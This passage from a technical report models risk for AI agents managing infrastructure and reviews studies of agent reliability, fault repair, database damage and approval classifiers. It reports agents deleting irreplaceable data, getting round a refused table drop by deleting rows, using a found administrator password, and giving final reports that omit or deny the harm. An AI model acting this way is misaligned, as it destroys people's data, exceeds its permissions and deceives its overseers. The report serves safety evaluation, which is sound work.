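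The counts of attackers and attempts do not carry over to production infrastructure. The link between capability and risk may also be reversed, because a more capable model gives a criminal more help but may make fewer mistakes when deleting volumes. The no-AI baseline must change too, for example to the rate at which the company's own engineers delete the wrong volume.

Murray and colleagues leave out one term that a storage company should keep. Models of this kind normally include a *leak*, the probability that harm occurs by a path nobody has listed. With listed paths of probability p₁ to pₘ and a leak λ,

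P(harm) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)…(1 − pₘ)

They set λ to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that their list is incomplete. If the listed paths in the storage example add up to 0.00005 per proposal, a leak of the same size would double the risk. No test can measure the leak directly, but a company could roughly estimate it by counting how many of its past incidents involved a path missing from its earlier analyses.

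### What risk modellers regard as unsolved

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts on modelling AI risk. Their paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. Murray and Wisakanto are co-authors, so the paper's list of open problems comes partly from people who developed the methods.

Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The number of possible pairwise dependencies grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. The storage example has five inputs, and its estimate of 0.52 losses a year accounts for only two dependencies. A more detailed model could include more, but the participants doubted that the available data would support the extra detail.

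Another is coverage. Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. As a result, many estimates are lower bounds, which can help a company choose between improvements but cannot show that a system is safe enough.

Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce, and the workshop did not settle whether professional forecasters or language models could replace them. Using language models also risks circularity, because the estimator may share the weaknesses of the system it assesses. The storage company would face this problem most directly if it used the agent's own model to estimate how often that model misjudges a volume.

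Validation is the hardest problem for catastrophic risks, because modellers cannot wait for catastrophes to check their predictions. The storage company can check some of its predictions within months, because restores from the deletion window are frequent enough. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation when the whole model cannot be tested.

They also recommend building several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions that all the models support. Under different assumptions about dependence, the storage example gives 0.1, 0.18, 0.52 or 2.6 expected losses a year. All four estimates are at least ten times the company's target of 0.01, so the company knows it needs better barriers even if it doesn't know which estimate is right.

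Finally, the participants wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption, and to review the assumption on fixed dates and whenever circumstances change. For the storage agent, one assumption might be that owners notice a missing volume within seven days. The company would need to review it after buying a business with seasonal jobs, or after giving the agent access to another team's account.

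## Experiments on long chains of tool calls

The storage example assumes that 2% of the agent's proposals are unsafe. Before each proposal, the agent makes many tool calls to list volumes, read labels and query usage records, and a mistake in any of them can make the proposal unsafe. The simplest way to estimate the combined effect is to multiply the success rates of the steps. Patel and colleagues did this for 100 steps at 99% accuracy and got about a 37% chance that every step succeeds.

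Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the effect of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest (Fortune, 2025). In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) calculate that only 35% of ten-step workflows would succeed if each step were 90% reliable. They concede that the real success rate can be lower, because a shared outage causes several failures at once, or higher, because retries and human help prevent some failures.

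The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that its error rate stays the same whatever has happened so far. Experiments on long tasks suggest that both assumptions are often wrong.

### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Postman, is the most direct test. It gave 19 models 467 tasks in 13 simulated systems, which the agents controlled through web requests. Of these, 241 have a single subtask and 226 are chains of up to 20 subtasks in a system that keeps the effects of earlier calls. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report it. A run passes only if an automated check finds that the system state and the values in the agent's final answer are both correct.

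The models passed 92.9% of runs with one subtask and 74.4% of runs with 20. Wan and colleagues calculated that only 41.4% of the 20-subtask runs would succeed if subtasks failed independently at the rates measured for each model and system. For runs with two subtasks, the predicted rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate, although larger errors for individual systems partly cancelled out.

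The 74.4% comes from nine systems. It excludes two others in which no model completed the 20-subtask chain, and including them lowers the figure to 60.9%. Both of those chains have working solutions, but their instructions omit steps that the grader checks, which may explain the failures.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between 74.4% and 41.4%. One is that the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so an agent can skip any others. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. A chain of 20 may therefore contain far fewer than 20 chances to fail. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks and 72.7% of the longest chains, which is about the pass rate expected for six independent subtasks (0.949^6 ≈ 73%).

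The other explanation is that a model that handles the early subtasks in a system tends to handle the later ones too, a positive dependence that makes the whole chain more likely to succeed. The pass rates do not show how much each explanation contributes.

In 169 of the 219 failed runs on the longest chains (77%), the system reached the correct state and only the final answer was wrong or incomplete. Two of the nine systems produced 167 of these runs, so the 77% may not apply to other systems. Still, a task failure rate can overstate harm, for example if a storage agent deletes exactly the right volumes and then reports the wrong list. It can also understate harm, because the grader checks for required results and could miss damage elsewhere.

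Agents asked for clarification or reported that they were blocked in only seven of the 219 failed runs. They were also inconsistent. Given five attempts at each task in the benchmark, every model solved between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Consistency matters for actions such as deleting storage, because a later success may not undo the damage from an earlier failure.

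### Tasks grouped by human working time

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

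The paper's main examples are two of the weaker models. For Qwen3 30B, it treats the 30-minute to two-hour tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones and predicts a success rate of 0.758^4 ≈ 33%. The actual rate was 22%. For Mistral Nemo, it treats the 5-to-30-minute tasks as twice as long as the shortest ones and predicts 29%, but the actual rate was 12%.

The full results support the claim less well. Eight of the ten models did better on the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours than the same fourth-power rule predicted. DeepSeek V3 achieved 85% against a prediction of 74%, and Mistral Nemo 12% against 8%. Six of the ten fell short of the prediction on the 5-to-30-minute tasks, one by only a fraction of a percentage point. Success therefore dropped sharply at first and then levelled off, a pattern that steadily accumulating errors would not produce.

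A likely reason is that each time group contains different tasks. Human time is also a poor measure of the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of the same length. Partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest programming tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

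With fixed error rates, positively correlated errors make a chain more likely to succeed, but Khanal and colleagues also argue mathematically that they make it less likely to.

### Error rates that rise after an error

Short tests can still make long tasks look too safe if one error leads to more. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied agent runs in which each step was labeled correct or incorrect and people had checked the labels. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

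Part of this jump may arise because difficult tasks produce more errors throughout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's history, and the model's later answers became less accurate.

When errors cluster, multiplying the average success rate per step underestimates the share of runs without errors. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was correct, the software engineering rates imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. An analyst who uses this average expects 0.952^28 ≈ 25% of 28-step runs to contain no errors. The correct figure is 0.97^28 ≈ 43%, because the higher error rate applies only after an error has occurred.

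Estimating the risk of a long run by multiplying the success rates of short runs can make the long run look safer than it is, because a short run may end before an early error has caused a failure.

Clustered errors could therefore explain why success was above the product of the step success rates in one experiment and below it in another. The two studies cannot confirm this, because neither measured how error rates changed from step to step. Wan and colleagues' design is better suited to testing the multiplication rule, since they extended chains within one system and compared the results with that system's performance on the subtasks. However, their selective grading made long chains easier.

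Studies that fit curves to success rates at different task lengths disagree about whether agents fail at a constant rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggested a constant failure rate. If so, doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that this geometric decline fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length. Ord later concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on.

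*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to decline over a run even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a 99.9% success rate per step and the other half 95%. Average success is then 79% over 10 steps and 46% over 100, whereas extrapolating from the 10-step figure would give only 10% over 100. This happens because hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that continue are increasingly those on easy tasks.

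Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two effects. For the five strongest models in an older METR data set, the results were evidence against a steady or falling failure rate within tasks. In a newer data set, the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human times. Zhao's conclusions require several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. A better experiment would test the same task at several lengths.

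### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and most errors were bad decisions or invented facts. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents usually ignored that evidence or mentioned it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

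Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. In 34 of the 95 runs, a response followed, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the faulty state. New plans typically changed the next action but still relied on the mistaken belief. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

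These figures do not measure how often agents recover in general, because the sample excluded successful runs, and agents that fully repaired the fault would often have succeeded. Rahman and colleagues included successful runs and found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how well it agrees with human annotators on the same questions. As a partial check, they compared its error locations with existing human labels for 88 runs. The two were within one step in 59% of cases, but the human labels marked the decisive mistake rather than the earliest one. The runs also involved question answering and programming in test environments. In 92 of the 95, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study has little direct evidence about damage to production infrastructure.

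The paper also reports a text search, independent of the annotation, of a larger set of 58 runs from one of the systems. The search found that 26 runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An error rate for the model's own steps would not include this kind of failure.

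### A model with contamination and recovery

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters. A run is *clean* if it contains no active error, *contaminated* if it contains an error that has not yet caused failure, and *failed* if the harm is irreversible. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If r is the chance that a contaminated run recovers at each step, then

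next clean share = 0.97 × clean + r × contaminated

next contaminated share = 0.03 × clean + (0.95 − r) × contaminated

The rest of the runs have failed. Starting with only clean runs, the model gives these results after 50 steps.

| Chance of recovery per step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 57.0% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 11.9% | 32.1% |
| 25% | 73.1% | 7.4% | 19.5% |
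| 50% | 83.6% | 4.6% | 11.8% |

Without recovery, 43% of runs survive, and almost half of those contain an error that could still cause harm. If half of the contaminated runs recover at each step, 88% survive. The error rate is 3% per step in both cases. Compounding it over 50 steps gives 0.97^50 ≈ 22%, which is only the share of runs that never had an error.

The model also shows why short tests can overestimate survival in longer runs. Without recovery, about 95% of runs survive the first 10 steps. Raising the unrounded figure to the fifth power predicts 76% survival over 50 steps, far above the actual 43%. With 50% recovery, the same method predicts 90%, close to the actual 88%. Multiplying short-run results therefore works better when agents quickly correct their errors.

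The percentages are illustrative, and real rates are unlikely to stay fixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run. Recovery also depends on feedback from the environment. Rahman and colleagues report that software agents overlooked most of their mistakes but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, because they lacked this feedback.

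### What per-step rates add to a risk estimate

Per-step rates can support a guaranteed minimum, provided they hold in the worst case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that checks each intermediate result and retries if the check rejects it. Suppose that, after any sequence of correct steps, the check rejects a result with probability at most ρ, and an accepted result is wrong with probability at most α. With up to R attempts at each of N steps,

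P(all steps correct) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

The steps need not be independent, because the two limits apply whatever happened earlier in a correct run. With 100 steps, 12 attempts per step, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.0002, the minimum is about 96%. More attempts make the system less likely to get stuck, but only a better check or a better model makes accepted results more accurate. An average error rate from a benchmark cannot replace α, because the error rate may be higher in some situations.

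Per-step error rates can help explain why 2% of the storage agent's proposals are unsafe. If 20 steps precede each proposal, an error rate of 0.1% per step would make about 2% of proposals unsafe, assuming the agent corrects none of its errors and each one leads to an unsafe proposal. The company could then compare the benefit of more accurate steps with that of better error correction. Correcting errors before a deletion is especially valuable because an agent that notices its mistake afterwards may finish the task properly but still be unable to restore the volume.

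Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across their runs, including some in runs that counted as successful. None of the actions was necessary, and 75% were irreversible. In one successful run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

The company should therefore estimate the 2% from complete runs of realistic length, judging each proposal by the harm it would cause rather than by whether the agent finished its task. It should also record which unsafe proposals came from the same run. Its 200 unsafe proposals a year might come from 200 separate runs, or from ten runs, each with 20 bad deletions that followed from one early mistake. The rate per proposal is the same, but in the second case a single failure of the barriers could destroy 20 volumes.

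## Experiments in which agents repair or damage test systems

Researchers use *fault injection* to see how an agent affects a whole system without risking a live service. They build a test copy of a system, break it on purpose, let the agent act, and then measure the system's state.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind. Its software can kill a process, make calls to the operating system fail, corrupt part of a disk or put a wrong port number in a configuration file, while simulated users keep sending requests. An automated check then tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the problems, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of unrelated disturbance. When an agent's diagnosis was wrong, its repair still worked 22% to 62% of the time.

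A high repair rate does not show that the repairs were safe. *Incident-Arena* (2026) lists SREGym and two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, among those that do not check whether a repair lasts. The experiments below are more useful for estimating risk because they limit harm or measure it.

### A policy with a limit on false remediation

In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Chengxiao Dai and colleagues trained a policy to decide whether to act. They ran Train Ticket, a test application made of 41 small services, and injected 11 types of fault, such as dropped network packets and killed programs. They tried repairs in separate copies of the system, which they reset each time. This produced 8,320 decision records from 1,664 incidents. They counted a repair as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds.

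Before acting, the policy calculates three risks for each possible action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = [b, 1 − ρ, u]

The first, b, is the blast radius, the average over all services of the estimated chance that the action will disturb them:

b = (1/41) × Σᵥ σ(Σₖ αₖ (Aᵏ)ᵥ,ₜ)

Here A is a table of which services depend on which, and (Aᵏ)ᵥ,ₜ measures how strongly service v is linked to the target t in k steps, for k from 0 to 3. The weights αₖ, learned from the records, set how much each distance counts, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The second risk is irreversibility, where ρ is the predicted chance that a rollback will succeed in time. The third, u, is uncertainty. Five models each predict the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and u is their average distance from the mean prediction:

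u = (1/5) × Σₘ ‖fₘ − f̄‖

The policy rejects an action if any of the three risks exceeds its threshold. In one incident, a network fault cut off the payment service, and the fixed runbook (a list of one repair for each type of fault) chose a restart. The restart's risks were 0.52, 0.59 and 0.38. The policy rejected it because the second, irreversibility, was above its threshold of 0.55. The policy drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

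Dai and colleagues also set a limit on the expected rate of false remediation during training. The training procedure penalizes false remediations, raising the penalty when their rate is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is below. Their main result uses a limit of 10%.

| Policy | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Decisions escalated to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
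| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Gated policy, 5% budget | 80.3% | 7.8% | 48.2% |
| Gated policy, 10% budget | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Gated policy, 20% budget | 76.8% | 16.2% | 18.4% |

The 11.2% rate exceeds the 10% budget, even though Dai and colleagues call the budget a hard requirement. With about 1,250 decisions in the test set, chance could explain a gap of 1.2 percentage points. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 7.8% rate under the 5% budget. Dai and colleagues' argument allows for an overshoot, because it bounds the rate by the budget plus two error terms, one for mistakes in the policy's value estimates and one for limited data. The bound also holds only if the training records cover the situations the policy will meet. They say that nobody can verify this condition in practice and that the bound is not a formal guarantee. The budget therefore adjusts the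 rate but does not cap it. Judging from the table, an operator who needs a rate of 10% should set the budget at about 8% and then measure the result.

Much of the improvement may also come from acting less often. The budget applies to all decisions, including escalated ones, but the paper does not say whether the reported rates do too. If they do, the gated policy's rate among the decisions it did not escalate is at least 11.2/63.5 = 17.6%, hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%, and escalating 36.5% of the runbook's decisions at random would have given 11.6%. But rival trained policies that escalated about 34% of decisions had rates of 13.8% to 14.8%, which would then be worse than random escalation. That would be surprising, so the rates may instead cover only executed actions, in which case the improvement is real.

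The training records came from a simulated operator that picked an action at random a quarter of the time. The faults came from Chaos Mesh. Clark and colleagues criticise tools like this for creating symptoms, such as a killed program, rather than defects. They argue that the only real repair is to switch off the tool. A policy trained this way has had little training on wrong settings or faulty code.

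### A rule that repairs must not make things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, took a different approach, which lets the agent try risky repairs but undoes those that fail. Their system measures the severity of an incident as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w are positive and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each attempted repair is a transaction:

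1. Record the state of the system.
2. Run at most 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the changes.
4. Otherwise, undo all of them.

Severity measured between transactions provably never rises above its starting level, because reading the system changes nothing, a repair is kept only if it has not raised the severity, and an undone repair returns the system to its previous state. In one example, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Severity can still rise during a transaction, and users experience that rise. In the same set of examples, a successful upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11.

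The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock on its own agents, but the lock would not stop an engineer from making a change at the same time. To make undo possible, STRATUS blocks commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects an outside system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

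With GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 AIOpsLab problems, compared with 6 for the benchmark's own agent. STRATUS repaired only 2 when the researchers allowed a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed repairs. This suggests that failed repairs made later ones harder, though the numbers are small. On ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 problems. In eight of the 18, restarting the programs was enough because the injected fault did not survive a restart. Restarting would not fix a persistent fault in production. Clark and colleagues later ran STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired 78.5% of their problems in a quiet system and 61.1% when unrelated disturbances occurred at the same time.

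The rule would not protect the quarterly volume. Deleting an idle volume triggers no alert, breaks no service agreement and leaves every machine healthy, so the severity would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. The data would survive only because STRATUS had replaced the deletion with a move.

### Trying the repair in a simulation first

GuardedAct, Cai and Yu's repair system, tests each proposed action in a simulated copy before it touches the real system. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds. From this, GuardedAct calculates a blast radius B, which adds up the services within three steps of the target, weighted by their traffic and by the share of the simulation they spend in a degraded state. It then calculates

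rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r)

where r is a fixed reversibility score for the type of action and Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions. An action with a score of at least 0.6 runs automatically, and a person reviews the others.

Cai and Yu injected five faults into a social-network application, 100 times each. When a language model acted directly, the collateral damage rate was 25.6%. Restricting it to five types of action reduced the rate to 14.2% without human review, and the full system reduced it to 5.2% while sending 35% of actions to a person. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) reports that restricting and validating actions had a larger effect in a deliberately pessimistic simulation, cutting agent-caused harm from 77% to 4%.

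Cai and Yu define collateral damage as the percentage of previously unaffected services that degrade after a repair, so the 5.2% average is not a probability of harm per action. It could mean that most repairs disturb one or two services, or that one repair in twenty disturbs nearly all of them.

The formula also has a weakness, because Bₘₐₓ depends on the other candidates. Suppose the model proposes only a restart, with r = 0.1. Its blast radius is the largest, so its score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a person reviews it. If the model adds a second action with a blast radius 2.5 times as large, the restart's score rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and it runs automatically, although it is no safer. A fixed value for Bₘₐₓ would remove this problem.

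### What limits the damage in a database

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how much of the damage depends on the model, the permissions and the database software. Real deletions of production databases prompted the study. The researchers built a fictional shop with a production and a test area, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a loss only if a protected record was still missing or altered after they had tried the database's built-in recovery features.

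In the first part, scripts made 22 kinds of mistake in four database products, with no language model involved. Of the 80 combinations of mistake and product, 68 caused permanent data loss when there was no backup, and none did with the vendor's minimum backup. This confirms that the documented procedures work, but the conditions were ideal because the backup was recent and no customer had added data since.

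In the second part, small open models worked on tasks such as freeing disk space or cleaning up the test area, all with hidden hazards. Each product in the table had 432 trials in each setting. The restricted login follows the principle of least privilege. In most products it can change or delete individual records but cannot remove a whole table or its equivalent.

| Database product | Any protected record lost, default login | Original records lost, default login | Original records lost, restricted login |
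|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

The first two columns of figures differ because agents often deleted only a backup copy stored beside the data. The restricted login worked well for Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands that had caused nearly all the losses. It did little to protect original records in PostgreSQL and MySQL, where agents caused most losses by deleting individual records, which the login allowed. In some trials the agent tried to empty a table, was refused, and deleted the rows instead. Agents also found an administrator's password in 106 trials with the restricted login and used it in 24 of them.

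Cassandra did best because it takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. Agents initially destroyed protected records in 14.4% of its default trials, and the snapshots restored all of them. ClickHouse can restore a table within eight minutes of its removal but cannot restore deleted rows, and a quarter of its losses remained after recovery. Kaya and colleagues tried the recovery within seconds, so these are best-case figures. The owner of a volume used only once a quarter would notice a loss too late to recover the data within eight minutes.

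The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with losses ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across four models. All four were small, and Kaya and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models. The 432 trials also provide much less evidence than 432 independent trials would, because repeating a task with a different random seed gave the same result about 95% of the time, and there were only about a dozen distinct tasks per database.

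An operator cannot rely on the agent to report what needs restoring. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent gave no adequate report, usually because it reached its turn limit first. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates reported incidents in simulated environments. In 77 of the 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model's final message omitted or denied the harm.

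### How often agents make unsafe proposals

The storage example assumes that 2% of proposals are unsafe. The closest published measurements are of how often coding agents go beyond what a harmless request asks for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products on 500 tasks, such as tidying a folder that contains both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. The share of runs with an out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%.

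How often an agent overstepped depended more on the surrounding software than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which prompts for confirmation before continuing. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, so the lower rate was not a result of doing less work.

The wording of requests also affected how often agents overstepped. In a set of 76 tasks, one model in Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that text. The difference was 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where other features of the tasks also varied. A company that tests its agent with carefully scoped requests may therefore underestimate how often the agent will overstep on the requests its staff actually write.

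Other features of the study also make its rates too high to apply to everyday work. Every task contains a trap, and Qu and colleagues kept only tasks in which a reckless script would fall into more traps than a cautious one. In a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the automated judge's alarms were false. *SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, but it steered the runs towards tasks that provoke overstepping. Kaya and colleagues report that *SABER* (2026) found safety violations in more than 54% of scored runs for every model.

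Operations benchmarks are closer to the storage agent's work. *InfraBench* (2026) examined logs from 515 infrastructure trials and found two bypasses of security controls and three destructive file operations, including the deletion of live database files. These counts are a minimum, because the reviewers may not have examined every action.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and compared each agent with a run in which nobody intervened. Between 0% and 34.9% of the agents' changes fell outside the part of the system affected by the incident. In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, service for users was worse than in the run without intervention, by up to 50%. One of the seven was a fixed runbook with no language model. Small differences may be noise, since a method that apparently made no changes scored up to 7% better than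 the run without intervention.

A rate of 2% is therefore plausible, but the published evidence cannot confirm it. Expected losses are proportional to this rate, so using the lowest or highest rate in Qu and colleagues' range would change the estimate of 0.52 permanent losses a year to about 0.05 or 7. They also counted runs rather than proposals, and one run can contain many proposals.

### Real load, rare states and irreplaceable data

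Most of these experiments present one fault at a time in a small system with artificial traffic. Tian and colleagues found that one agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full hour. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so load may not explain the whole drop. Sixty faults an hour is far from normal, but the result suggests that a test with few faults might poorly predict an agent's behaviour during a major outage.

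Rare states are harder to reproduce. Clark and colleagues created one by combining heavy traffic, short time limits and up to 30 automatic retries. A brief slowdown then causes so many retries that the system stays overloaded after the slowdown ends. No agent identified both interacting causes in failures of this kind. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right 17.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% on problems from older benchmarks. An agent's average score on familiar faults is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles unusual ones.

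Researchers reset the test system after each trial, so its data is replaceable, and they can count only the losses that their scoring covers. Kaya and colleagues later noticed that in 19 of 612 trials, agents had "fixed" a failing report by deleting unprotected production orders. Their main measure had missed these deletions.

The storage company could fill part of this gap with its own records. It could give the agent the volume list, labels and usage records from a year ago, ask which volumes to delete, and check whether anyone used those volumes in the year since. The agent would face real quarterly jobs and labelling mistakes, and nothing would be at risk. This test would measure the rate of unsafe proposals, but the company would still have to restore volumes to test the reliability of the deletion window and the backup.

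## Tests of automated checks and human approval

The storage example assumes that the policy check misses 20% of unsafe proposals and that the approver accepts half of those it misses, but both figures are invented. Measured miss rates for real classifiers and people range from under 4% to over 85%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of test cases, so a company cannot simply copy a published rate.

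### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each risky command. In auto mode, a language-model classifier makes that decision instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

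Of 1,053 testers who were each shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had less at stake than an engineer responsible for a live database, so they may have been less careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

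Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers approved 86% of all the commands but 95% of the 116 that the classifier missed. Placing these testers after the classifier would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The 95% is the rate to enter in the event tree.

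### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though a user may reject a plan only to change it. Most permission requests are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible.

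In the storage example, the approval rate differs little between good and bad approvers. The approver sees 9,840 proposals a year, of which 40 are unsafe. A perfect approver would approve 99.6% of all proposals, one who accepts half of the unsafe ones would approve 99.8%, and one who approves everything without reading it would approve 100%.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for its Codex agent shows that a high approval rate can go with a low miss rate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer approves about 99% of real requests and denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. To tell a careful approver from a careless one, a company has to insert proposals it knows are unsafe and count the refusals.

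### Why tests of one classifier disagree

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for operations work. Each request made the user's goal clear but did not fully specify the target, the blast radius or the level of risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Anthropic's figure comes from a sample of 52, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so chance does not explain the gap between the two results.

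Part of the explanation is that 36.8% of the actions in the test never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts some routine changes from review. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did examine and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Differences in the test cases explain much of the remaining gap between the two results. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they are mistakes that people noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Ji and colleagues built their tasks around requests that leave the limits of consent unclear, which makes this error more likely. They attribute the difference to the workload and do not consider the two results contradictory.

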